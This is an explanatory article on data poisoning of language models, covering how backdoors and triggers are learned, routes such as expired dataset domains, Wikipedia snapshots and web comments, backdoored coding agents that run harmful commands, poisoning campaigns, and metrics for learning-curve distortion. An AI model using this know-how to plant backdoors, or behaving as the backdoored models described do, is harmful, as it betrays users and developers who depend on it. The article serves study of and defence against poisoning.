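# Data poisoning of language models and the learning curve as a measure of resilience

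## What is data poisoning, and how can it steer what a language model learns?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data, so that ordinary training produces what an attacker wants. The attacker either adds documents to the data or alters documents already in it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are unusually exposed because developers train them on far more text than anyone could check, much of it from the public web. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "data poisoning" for attacks that change only the data. It uses "model poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker also controls the training procedure and hands over a finished model.

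Prompt injection is a different attack, in which someone hides instructions in text that a trained model reads while in use. An OECD summary of the 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, lists it separately from poisoning. Accidental bad data, such as garbled pages and wrong labels, can also harm a model, but it isn't poisoning because nobody chose it for its effect.

Data poisoning is older than language models. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces research on attacking learned classifiers to work on spam filters in 2004. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. Those messages contained a whole dictionary of everyday words, so a filter trained on them as spam went on to block legitimate mail. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector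 Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov showed that a single crafted training point could raise the error rate of a support vector machine, a kind of classifier popular at the time, from 2–5% to 15–20% on small handwritten-digit tasks, far more than one random wrong label did.

### How a language model learns

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In training, the penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The loss is the average penalty over many tokens.

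Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and is easier to picture. A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. The exponential also turns a difference between two losses into a ratio between two perplexities, so if poison raises the loss by 0.05, perplexity goes up by about 5%. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) uses this conversion to compare poisoned and clean models.

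Training lowers the loss through a very long series of small corrections. At each step the computer takes a batch of examples and works out a gradient for each one. The gradient holds one number per parameter (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and gives the direction in which the loss on that example rises fastest. The computer averages the gradients and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

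θ_new = θ − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

Here θ stands for the parameters, η for the step size, B for the number of examples in the batch and g₁ to g_B for their gradients. Practical training methods also smooth this average across steps and rescale it.

Pretraining, the first and longest stage, applies this procedure to enormous collections of text. The resulting model continues documents fluently but does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous ones. Post-training turns it into an assistant or agent. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue next-token training on prompts paired with good answers. Preference learning uses judgements about which of two answers is better to make the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training reinforces those that score well. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Poisoning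 in Deep Learning* that each stage uses its own data, which gives attackers a separate opportunity at each one.

A learning curve plots a model's loss, or its score on some test, against training progress or the amount of data seen. In pretraining the loss on ordinary text falls steeply at first and then ever more slowly. One curve reveals little about poison, since a high loss may come from a small model or a short run. The informative comparison is with a matched clean run: same model, same token budget, same schedule, no poison. The gap between the two curves is the learning-curve distortion, a descriptive name for a family of related measures, since the field has no single standard metric of that name. Resilience is how little a given dose of poison changes what the model learns. (Biggio and Roli recommend a different plot, the "security evaluation curve", which has the strength of the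 attack on its horizontal axis instead of training progress.)

### What attackers want

Some attackers want to lower a model's general performance. In a harmless example, someone could scatter pages of random characters through the pretraining text of a small research model, which would then predict ordinary English a little worse everywhere. Security researchers call this an availability attack because it makes the system less usable for everyone. Halder and colleagues study this kind of damage by corrupting a controlled fraction of the pretraining tokens.

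Other attackers want to shift a model's behaviour on one topic and leave the rest alone. Fendley and colleagues review one attack that used fine-tuning examples to tie the name James Bond to positive sentiment. Another experiment in their review used the same method with 100 to 500 politically slanted answers, which were enough to slant the model's responses, even on subjects those answers did not cover.

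A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which may be a word, a phrase or a subtler feature such as a style of writing. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a harmless backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and a harmful one that made a model comply with dangerous requests it would otherwise refuse.

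A topic shift is not sharply distinct from a backdoor, because a topic acts as a trigger that ordinary users type all the time. But a well-known topic is harder to attack than a nonsense string the attacker invented, because clean training data contain many sentences about the topic, which compete with the poison, and none containing the string.

### What happens to a poisoned example in training

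In the German backdoor example, a batch might hold 512 documents, one of them poisoned. The poisoned document begins in English and switches to German after the trigger. Early in training on such documents, the model predicts more English, so it gives the German tokens a low probability and receives a large penalty. The resulting gradient has a weight of 1 in 512 in the batch average, and the parameters move slightly towards predicting German.

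That small move makes German slightly more likely after any English text, after any odd string, and after the exact trigger string. Most of the other 511 documents are English texts that continue in English. A general drift towards German raises the loss on them, so their gradients reverse it within a few steps. A few contain odd strings, such as serial numbers or typing errors, followed by English, and these reverse the drift after odd strings too. None contains the trigger, so hardly anything in the clean data reverses the change specific to it, and the next poisoned document's gradient adds to what the previous one left behind.

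Halder and colleagues give the mathematics of this opposing force for general corruption. If the poison rate ε is the fraction of training tokens that an attacker has corrupted, training minimises a mixture of two losses:

L = (1 − ε) · L_clean + ε · L_poison

To first order in ε, adding the poison shifts the parameters by −εH⁻¹g from the point where the clean loss is lowest. Here g is the gradient of the poison loss at that point, and H is the curvature of the clean loss, meaning how sharply it rises as the parameters move away in each direction. The parameters settle where the pull of the poison is balanced by the opposing pull of the clean data, which grows with distance and curvature. In a direction with a hundredth of the curvature, the same poison moves the parameters a hundred times as far.

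General corruption has to move the model in high-curvature directions, where the loss on ordinary text is sensitive to change. A triggered behaviour can instead lie in directions where the loss on clean text is almost flat. The claim about triggers is an inference, since Halder and colleagues do not study them and their theorem assumes some curvature in every direction. But a separate line of theory reaches the same conclusion.

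That theory describes how a gradient step on one example changes the model's prediction on another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which credits the analysis to Ren and Sutherland (2024), writes this change as a product of three factors. One is the error on the training example, which drives the change and sets its direction. Another converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in probability. The third, the one that matters for triggers, measures how similar the two examples are, using the gradients of the model's outputs on each. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates with handwritten digits that this similarity stays fairly stable during training. If the same holds for triggers, two documents that share a rare string will strongly reinforce each other in the part of the network that responds to that string, and a clean document will have little effect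 there.

Repetition also helps the attacker. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) argues that, because the trigger never varies, the gradients of poisoned examples point the same way and add up across a batch. It tested a classifier with a main branch and a "shortcut" branch, whose gradients began at equal size. Within six passes over the data, the shortcut branch's gradients dominated on poisoned examples, while the ratio between the two stayed near one on clean examples. However, when Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned examples into each batch, the German backdoor needed more of them in total. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poison, which would make sense if many copies in one batch still produce only one step.

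### Why a rare trigger works so well

The most precise results on triggers come from classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and carry over to language models only by analogy. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) considers a model with more input features than the clean data use. An attacker who puts the trigger in an unused feature can force the training procedure into "learning two classifiers in one", a correct one for ordinary inputs and the attacker's own for marked inputs. In this setting, the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs does not grow with the clean dataset, so the poisoned share can shrink towards zero. Souly and colleagues later found something similar in language models, where 250 documents sufficed at every size they tried. With enough unused dimensions, a random direction will very probably work as a trigger, so the attacker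 may not need to know the data.

This argument depends on the model having spare capacity. Manoj and Blum also prove that some learning problems cannot be backdoored, because no available model can fit both the clean data and the attacker's examples. Large language models have a great deal of spare capacity, so it would be surprising if they were protected in this way.

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) analyzes data that thin out gradually instead of stopping at a sharp edge. For a trigger of fixed size, the best direction for the attacker is the one in which clean examples become rare fastest.

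Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy*, calculate exactly how strong a backdoor trigger must be when the attacker controls only a small share of one class's training examples. They do this for a single artificial neuron that separates two classes. If the model's internal features are frozen, cutting the attacker's share a hundredfold requires a trigger ten times as strong. If the model learns its features, as modern networks do, a trigger about three times as strong is enough, because training builds a detector for the trigger. Accuracy on clean inputs does not change to first order in the poisoned share, so when that share is small, an ordinary accuracy test would barely reveal the poisoning. In experiments on synthetic data and three sets of small images, attackers had the same advantage against networks that learn their features, but the experiments did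 not include language models.

### How researchers score an attack

The attack success rate is the percentage of triggered tests in which the model does what the attacker wanted. For the German backdoor, that is the share of triggered generations that switch language. For behaviours that come in degrees, Fendley and colleagues score each test from 0 to 1 and average the scores, so a mildly insulting answer can count for less than a vicious one.

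A high success rate alone proves little, since a model that always wrote in German would score 100%. Researchers therefore also measure clean accuracy. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, this is the percentage of generations without the trigger that stay in the original language. In work on classifiers, it usually means accuracy on unpoisoned test data, and for language models researchers often report perplexity on clean text instead. To test whether the model responds only to the exact trigger, experimenters measure near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model carries on as normal after a similar string. A model that switched to German after any strange string could have high clean accuracy but low near-trigger accuracy.

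Attacks that produce gibberish require a different measure, because there is no single wrong answer to look for. Souly and colleagues have the model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compare the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They count the attack as successful if the trigger raises perplexity by more than 50, the level at which the text is noticeably degraded.

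The poison count is the number of poisoned documents or examples, and the poison rate is the fraction of the training data that is poisoned. Fendley and colleagues define the rate by examples, while Halder and colleagues define it by tokens. The two rates can differ greatly when poisoned documents are much longer or shorter than clean ones. In an extreme case, the spam-filter attack, 204 poisoned emails made up 2% of the messages. But in one version of the attack, those emails contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the entire original collection, so they made up about 86% of the training tokens.

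## How could poisoned text get into a training corpus?

In most poisoning experiments, the researchers put the poison in the training data themselves, but a real attacker has to find a way to get it there. Pretraining text comes mostly from web crawls and public datasets. Fine-tuning data may come from paid contractors, and many developers skip the early stages of training and build on a model that a stranger trained and shared. Researchers can measure how open each of these routes is to an attacker, though they have measured some much better than others.

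### Public datasets

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested whether an attacker could tamper with training data. They studied ten large datasets, most of them collections of captioned images. These are often too big, or legally too awkward, to distribute as files, so the maintainers publish a list of web addresses and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the domains on the list expire, and anyone who buys one can then serve different images from those the maintainers saw.

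In 2023 an attacker could buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of some 400 million images, for about $60 a year. That is roughly 40,000 images, and an attacker may need far fewer. When Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it, the model mislabelled a picture of their choosing 60% of the time.

The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests that arrived. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but their server returned only an error message. They also looked for signs that someone else had already poisoned the data this way, by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In a dataset for which they still had the original pictures, they found one such domain, which belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.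 They also checked a few thousand domains from LAION-400M and found nothing malicious.

Six of the datasets now publish a cryptographic hash of every image, which lets downloaders detect any change. Checking the hashes stops the attack but also rejects many harmless images, because websites often resize and re-encode pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their originals exactly.

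Wikipedia is more relevant to language models than captioned images are, because many text corpora include it. Developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia rather than the live site. Editors revert most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot taken before they do keeps the vandalised version permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, because the snapshots followed a predictable schedule, an attacker could have corrupted 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot. Their estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They based these figures on edit histories alone, without changing any articles, and expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below them. But 6.5% of English Wikipedia is hundreds of thousands of articles, so an attacker who fell far short of that could still corrupt a few hundred.

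### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. About 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. There is no trusted original to check these pages against, and no editor monitors them.

In July 2026, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked how much of this material an outsider could reach by posting comments on other people's websites. Their method, HalfLife, breaks the journey into stages, estimates the chance of passing each one and multiplies:

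P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

In the first stage, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a recent crawl and detected comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced existing comments in saved copies of those pages with short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and posted nothing on the real sites. They then ran the altered copies through tools used to build Dolma 3. The text extractor, which strips out menus and other clutter, kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The next steps were rules about features such as length and repetition, a filter for English, and a classifier that scores writing quality. Together, these steps let through 5.5% of the pages.

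The product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.0013, so an attempt to poison a page chosen at random from the crawl has a 0.13% chance of getting text into the training corpus. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%. To place the 250 documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments, an attacker would have to try 250 / 0.0013, or about 192,000 pages. The table shows those pages at each stage.

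| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left out of 192,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 6,528 |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,694 |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 1,352 |
| Page passes English filter | 40.4% | 546 |
| Page passes quality filter | 47.1% | 257 |

The last figure is slightly above 250 because 0.13% is rounded. Most attempts fail at the top of the table, where the attacker loses only the time spent finding that a page doesn't accept comments. The attacker would post something in only about 6,500 of the 192,000 attempts.

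The filters removed most of the remaining pages for reasons other than the poison. Pages with their natural comments passed 7.2% of the time, which Graf and colleagues did not consider significantly different from the 5.5% for pages with planted comments. The filters assess a page as a whole, and one short comment rarely changes the result. This may also be why using a language model to rewrite the planted comments over several rounds barely helped more of them get through.

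Graf and colleagues also examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages and found no text advertisements in them. Advertising networks insert their content only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl's crawler does not do, so advertising on someone else's page does not get text into the crawl.

The estimate of 192,000 pages is probably low, because a page that shows comments may not let a stranger add one. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that a saved page may not reveal protections against automated posting. In their separate count of comment platforms, only about 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account. If that share held for the main sample, the attacker would need about 850,000 pages, though this correction is rough because the page totals in the two counts do not match. The sample also includes only pages that Common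 Crawl had already fetched, so the estimate ignores the chance that the crawler never returns after the comment goes up. All the filtering figures come from one open pipeline, and the large AI companies run their own crawlers and filters, which may be stricter or looser.

Some developers now have a language model rephrase web text before training on it, which would weaken some attacks much more than others. In a test by Graf and colleagues, a plain claim that one product is better than another survived rephrasing in 65.3% of documents, a nonsense trigger word in 6.7%, and strings of random characters in 1.2%. The figure of 250 documents comes from triggered backdoors, so if the whole corpus were rephrased and only 6.7% of triggers survived, an attacker might need about fifteen times as many pages.

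Graf and colleagues also tested whether such comments change a model. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing small amounts of comment-style poison that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's choice than to the same sentence with the names swapped. In the largest model, this rate rose from 52.5% to 63.7% when poison made up 0.001% of the training tokens, and to 71.5% at 0.1%. After ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, the gap between the poisoned models of that size and the clean one shrank to about 2 or 3 percentage points.

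Graf and colleagues established that poison can get through a realistic pipeline, but their evidence that a few hundred comments would then affect a model is much weaker. The largest model was trained on around 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest dose amounted to some 520,000 tokens of poison. At about 50 tokens per comment, that is over 10,000 surviving comments, which would require attempts on about 8 million pages at the 0.13% rate. A smaller dose might have worked too, but they did not test one. Nor did they test whether a page with one poisoned comment has as much effect as one of Souly and colleagues' purpose-built documents, an assumption behind the figure of 192,000.

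### Fine-tuning data and shared models

A contractor who writes example answers for a developer can submit poisoned text directly, without relying on a crawler to collect it. Fine-tuning datasets are also small enough for one person to supply a noticeable share. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites earlier laboratory work in which as few as 100 poisoned examples let a trigger phrase manipulate a model's predictions on a wide range of tasks. This suggests what a dishonest contractor could achieve, but not how often one could get 100 such examples past a developer's checks.

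Coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands with little supervision, have made this route more worrying because a backdoor in one can do more than produce bad text. In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model) could lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study of such an attack. The researchers fine-tuned two open models, of 4 and 9 billion parameters, on about 2,400 solved coding tasks mixed with poisoned examples. The trigger was meant to make the agent issue a harmful command in the middle of an otherwise normal job.

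On code repositories unlike those in the training data, the attack never succeeded at poison rates up to 10%. It succeeded in 33–63% of trials at 25%, depending on the model and the harmful command, and in 84–95% at 50%. Syros and colleagues calculate these rates as a percentage of the original clean examples. They also added a clean example for every poisoned one, so at the 50% rate a quarter of all the training examples were poisoned. The 10% rate corresponds to about 240 poisoned examples, which failed on unfamiliar code even though a similar number, 250 documents, sufficed in pretraining. On tasks resembling the training data, the attack succeeded in at least 86% of trials at the two higher rates, so testing only on familiar tasks would have made it look much more reliable than it was.

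A contractor would probably struggle to supply a quarter of a developer's dataset unnoticed, but someone who publishes a finished model chooses all of its training data. Syros and colleagues have this second kind of attacker in mind, and Fendley and colleagues would call the attack model poisoning. The poisoned fine-tuning made the models worse at ordinary work. The smaller model's score fell from 42.9% to 38.1% on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software problems. A short round of reinforcement learning raised the score to 40.9%, and the backdoor still succeeded in 96% of trials. Someone choosing between models by their scores would have had little reason to avoid this one. Trying it out would not have helped much either, because according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a backdoored model behaves normally "under almost all conditions".

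An attacker who supplies a finished model may not need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor made by editing fewer than ten neurons in a capable agent model. The technique requires no retraining, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), so it is not data poisoning. But it means that clean training data does not guarantee that a downloaded model is free of backdoors. Kobie's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (2026) reports that Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

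Attackers have already used public model-sharing sites to spread ordinary malware. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites a 2024 report by the security company JFrog of model files on these sites that ran malicious code as soon as someone loaded them. The models themselves need not have learned anything harmful, but the attacks show that criminals know people download and trust these files. Safer file formats and scanners now deal with code that runs on loading, but they do not examine what a model has learned to do.

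### Real campaigns and deployed models

People are certainly trying to poison language models, but nobody has yet shown publicly that an attempt to corrupt training data has harmed a model in use.

The most open attempt to poison training data is Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026. Its organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and write on their website that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The project asks website owners to place hidden links on their pages that lead AI companies' crawlers to a practically endless supply of bad data, mainly code with logic errors and other bugs (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). An anonymous participant told The Register, a technology news site, that the members work for major US AI companies. Landymore reported no measured effect and was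 unsure how many sites would join or whether the companies would filter the material out.

In a passage reproduced in *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, The Register says the Poison Fountain campaign was inspired by Souly and colleagues' paper, which it describes as showing that a few malicious documents can "degrade model quality". That misreads the paper, which is about backdoors. When buggy code has no trigger, all the working code in the corpus counters its effect on the model. Poison Fountain might still do some damage if enough sites took part, but the paper gives no reason to expect damage from a few pages.

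Stories of chatbots repeating planted falsehoods are common, and most of them concern search. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a writer who published a made-up ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. Despite the article's title, the chatbots had almost certainly looked the page up when someone asked, because 24 hours is much too short for training. Search probably also explains the best-known success of a Reddit group devoted to data poisoning, which had 46,000 followers by August 2026. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), misinformation groups got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search company can fix such errors by blocking the page, but that would not remove a falsehood from a model's parameters.

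For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which studies influence operations, searched Common Crawl, a web archive used as training data, for articles from the Pravda network. This group of pro-Kremlin websites publishes enormous quantities of propaganda and, in DFRLab's view, almost certainly aims to influence language models. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is tiny compared with the roughly 2 billion pages in each monthly crawl, but the articles could have more influence on narrow subjects that few others write about.

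An article's presence in the archive does not mean that any model trained on it. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that had not been further trained as a chatbot, by giving it the opening of a known article and checking whether it produced the rest. The researchers could not properly test for Pravda articles, because most of them appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023. But the model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that promoted a false story about US-backed biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times that year.

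Whether propaganda got into the model seems to have depended a good deal on luck and on how the websites were built. The archive held nearly 10,000 pages from one site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Meta's filters may have removed them, or the model may have been trained on them without memorising them. Many pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms, were archived without their text, which appears only when a browser runs the page's code.

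DFRLab concludes that training data has "already been compromised". The RT article supports this in the sense that state propaganda got into a major model. It is less clear that this was poisoning, since RT publishes for human readers and may not have had language models in mind. The model's ability to recite the article when given its opening sentence also doesn't show that the model treats its claims as true or answers ordinary questions about Ukraine differently. Testing that would require a comparison with a model trained the same way but without the article, and DFRLab had only the model that Meta released.

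## How is the distortion of a learning curve measured?

DFRLab had only a finished model to test, but researchers who run their own poisoning experiments can also train a clean model and compare how it and the poisoned one learn. They do this in several ways, none of them standard. Fendley and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on poisoning language models and found "few standardizing metrics across different tasks and domains".

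Studies differ even in what they plot on the horizontal axis. Fendley and colleagues plot attack success against the poison rate, so each point on their curve comes from a separate, completed training run. Learning theorists usually plot error against the number of training examples, and *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) uses the phrase "poisoned learning curves" in that sense. Its curves show a classifier's excess error, meaning its error beyond that of the best available rule, as the dataset grows and the attacker controls a fixed share η of it. The paper proves that for every learning method, there is some data source and some attacker for which the excess error keeps returning to at least the order of √(dη), however much data the learner collects, where d measures how rich the learner's set of possible rules is. With d = 100 and η = 0.01%, √(dη) is 0.1, which corresponds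 to ten percentage points of excess error, up to a constant factor.

For language models, researchers more often follow a single training run from start to finish and plot either how much the poisoning harms the model's performance on ordinary text or how well the attack works.

### The gap in clean performance

Halder and colleagues compare a poisoned run with its matched clean run at the same point in training:

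Δ(ε, t) = P_poisoned(ε, t) / P_clean(t) − 1 = exp(L_poisoned − L_clean) − 1

P is perplexity and L is loss, both measured on clean text that neither model saw in training. The poison rate ε is the fraction of training tokens that are poisoned, and t is training progress. If the clean model has a loss of 3.00 at some checkpoint and the poisoned model has a loss of 3.02, their perplexities are 20.09 and 20.49, so Δ is about 2%. When the gap is large, Δ is noticeably bigger than the difference in loss. For example, a difference of 0.5 gives a Δ of 65%. Calculating Δ at every checkpoint gives a curve that stays at zero if the poison doesn't affect the model's performance on ordinary text.

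Halder and colleagues did this with models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They inserted poisoned sequences at random between the clean documents until they reached a token budget. A budget equal to 10% of the clean tokens gives a poison rate of 9.1%, because the poison also adds to the total. Each poisoned sequence contained a trigger followed by gibberish or French, but they measured Δ only on clean text. They prepared the data for the clean baseline in the same way, with a poison budget of zero. They tested each model every 500 training steps, or about 66 million tokens.

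The training schedule is the least obvious thing that a matched clean run must share with the poisoned one. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares runs with and without weight decay, a routine setting that keeps a model's parameters from growing too large. The run with weight decay had the higher loss at first and the lower loss at the end. If only the poisoned run used weight decay, Δ would start positive and turn negative, which might be mistaken for recovery from the poison.

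A long run stopped halfway is a poor baseline for a run that was planned to be half as long. Training usually takes smaller steps towards the end of its schedule, which lowers the loss, and the interrupted run hasn't reached that stage.

Both models must be tested on the same held-out text because some text is easier to predict. The text must also be clean, because the poisoned model would probably do better than the clean model on text containing the attacker's gibberish or French.

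At any given step, the two models have been trained on the same number of tokens, but the poisoned model has been trained on less clean text because some of its tokens were poison. Δ includes the increase in loss from that missing text. If doubling the data would lower the loss by 0.1, then 1% less clean text raises it by about 0.0015, which is negligible, but 10% less raises it by about 0.015, nearly as much as the whole gap in the example above. At high poison rates, it would therefore help to add a second baseline, a clean model trained on only as much clean text as the poisoned one.

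### Separating poison from chance

Two runs can match in all these respects and still end with different losses, because the model's parameters start at random values and the training documents are put in a random order. Experimenters control both with random seeds, numbers that determine a random-number generator's output.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured how seeds affect the loss of a model with 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens. Across five runs that differed in both kinds of seed, the loss had a standard deviation of about 0.008. If a clean run and a poisoned run each vary by that much independently, the gap between their losses has a standard deviation of about 0.012. A gap of 0.02 from a single pair of runs is then only 1.7 standard deviations from zero, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one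 time in twelve. With five runs of each kind, the standard error of the average gap falls to about 0.005, so an average gap of 0.02 is unlikely to be due to chance.

Other set-ups are less noisy. *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) found average standard deviations between 0.002 and 0.006 across four seeds, depending on the test set. In *Straight to Zero* (2025), five runs of a 111-million-parameter model varied very little, except when the step size was both very high and constant throughout training. In that case, the loss sometimes spiked and did not fully recover before training ended. If only one run of a pair had such a spike, it could easily be mistaken for the effect of poison.

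Individual runs can also be outliers even when the average noise is small. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) trained 45 new models, with nine seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Most trained in much the same way, but some were outliers. An experimenter with a single pair of runs can't tell whether one of them is an outlier.

Giving both runs the same seeds removes much of the noise. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, changing the seed for the starting parameters of a 124-million-parameter model shifted its smoothed training loss by 0.011 on average, and changing the data order shifted it by 0.016. Part of the second shift may come from the text and not the models, because changing the data order also changes the batches on which training loss is measured. This is another reason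 to use fixed held-out text. Runs that shared both seeds differed by less than 0.003, even with different learning-rate schedules, as long as the schedules were equivalent according to the theory under test.

Sharing seeds is harder in a poisoning experiment because inserting a poisoned document pushes back all the later text, so the two models read different batches from then on. An experimenter can avoid this by replacing clean documents with poisoned ones of the same length, but the runs may still differ for reasons unrelated to the content of the poison. *Pre-training under infinite compute* cites earlier findings that a very small disturbance during training is enough to cause most of the variation in a model's final loss. Repeated runs are therefore still needed, even though shared seeds are useful.

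Halder and colleagues pool checkpoints within 15% of a target token count. This smooths out fluctuations within a run but not differences between runs, and they do not mention repeating any run with new seeds. The omission matters most at their lowest poison rates, where the expected effect is smallest.

### The attack-success curve

A backdoor may leave performance on ordinary text untouched, and then Δ stays near zero however well the attack works. To follow the attack itself, experimenters test each checkpoint on triggered inputs and plot the success rate, S, against training progress or against n, the number of poisoned examples the model has seen so far. A convenient summary is the exposure at which the curve first reaches some threshold c:

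n_c = the smallest n for which S(n) ≥ c

For example, suppose an attack succeeds in 10% of tests after the model has seen 100 poisoned documents and in 55% after 150. A straight line between those points crosses 50% at about 144 documents, so n_c is about 144. For a given attack, a more resilient model has a higher n_c.

The choice of horizontal axis can change what the curves seem to show. Souly and colleagues spread a fixed number of poisoned documents evenly through training runs of very different lengths. Halfway through a run with 250 poisoned documents, every model has trained on about 125 of them. At the standard budget of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 600 million parameters has by then trained on 6 billion tokens, and a model with 13 billion parameters has trained on 130 billion. If both models learn the backdoor at that point, their curves coincide when plotted against poisoned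 documents but lie far apart when plotted against tokens. Souly and colleagues mostly plot against poisoned documents, because they wanted to know whether the number of these documents determines the attack's success. They trained every configuration with three seeds and shaded the area between the highest and lowest results, which shows how much of any difference could be noise.

The gibberish experiment uses the same model's output without the trigger as its control, rather than a matched clean run, which avoids training a second model. But a strange string at the end of a prompt might disturb a clean model's writing too. This hardly matters when the rise in perplexity is as large as those recorded, more than 200 by the end of training, but it could matter for subtler behaviours. Testing a clean model on the same triggered prompts would show whether the string itself has an effect.

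The threshold is also a matter of judgement. If Souly and colleagues had required a rise in perplexity of 100 instead of 50, they would have reached the same conclusion about the finished models, but the crossing point would have come later. Values of n_c from different experiments can be compared only if the thresholds are the same.

Success rates can also miss the early stages of learning. If the probability of the attacker's chosen answer rises from 0.1% to 10%, the model still seldom gives that answer, and a small set of tests may barely show the change. But the loss on that answer falls from 6.9 to 2.3.

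### The backdoor learning curve

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, use this loss instead of the success rate. They also replace training time with the weight that training gives to the poison. The model's parameters, written w here, are those that minimise a sum:

w*(β) = the w that minimises L(clean data, w) + β · L(poisoned data, w) + λ · Ω(w)

The last term is regularisation, which penalises large parameters to keep a classifier simple, and λ sets its strength. At β = 0 the poison has no effect on training, and at β = 1 a poisoned example counts as much as a clean one. The backdoor learning curve is the loss of the model w*(β) on test data containing the trigger, as β goes from 0 to 1. Each point on the curve is the loss of a different fully trained model. If the curve drops steeply near β = 0, the model learns the backdoor even when the poison has very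 little weight in training.

Cinà and colleagues measure vulnerability by the slope at β = 0. To calculate it, they start from the fact that the gradient of the whole sum is zero at its minimum, whatever the value of β. Differentiating that condition with respect to β gives

H · dw*/dβ + g_poison = 0, so dw*/dβ = −H⁻¹ g_poison

where g_poison is the gradient of the loss on the poisoned training examples and H is the curvature of the sum, including the penalty. This is the same kind of parameter shift as in Halder and colleagues' theory, with β in place of the poison rate. Multiplying it by g_test, the gradient of the loss on triggered test data, gives the slope of the curve:

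slope = −g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_poison

The slope is strongly negative when the parameter changes that fit the poison also lower the loss on triggered tests, and when there is little curvature in the direction of those changes.

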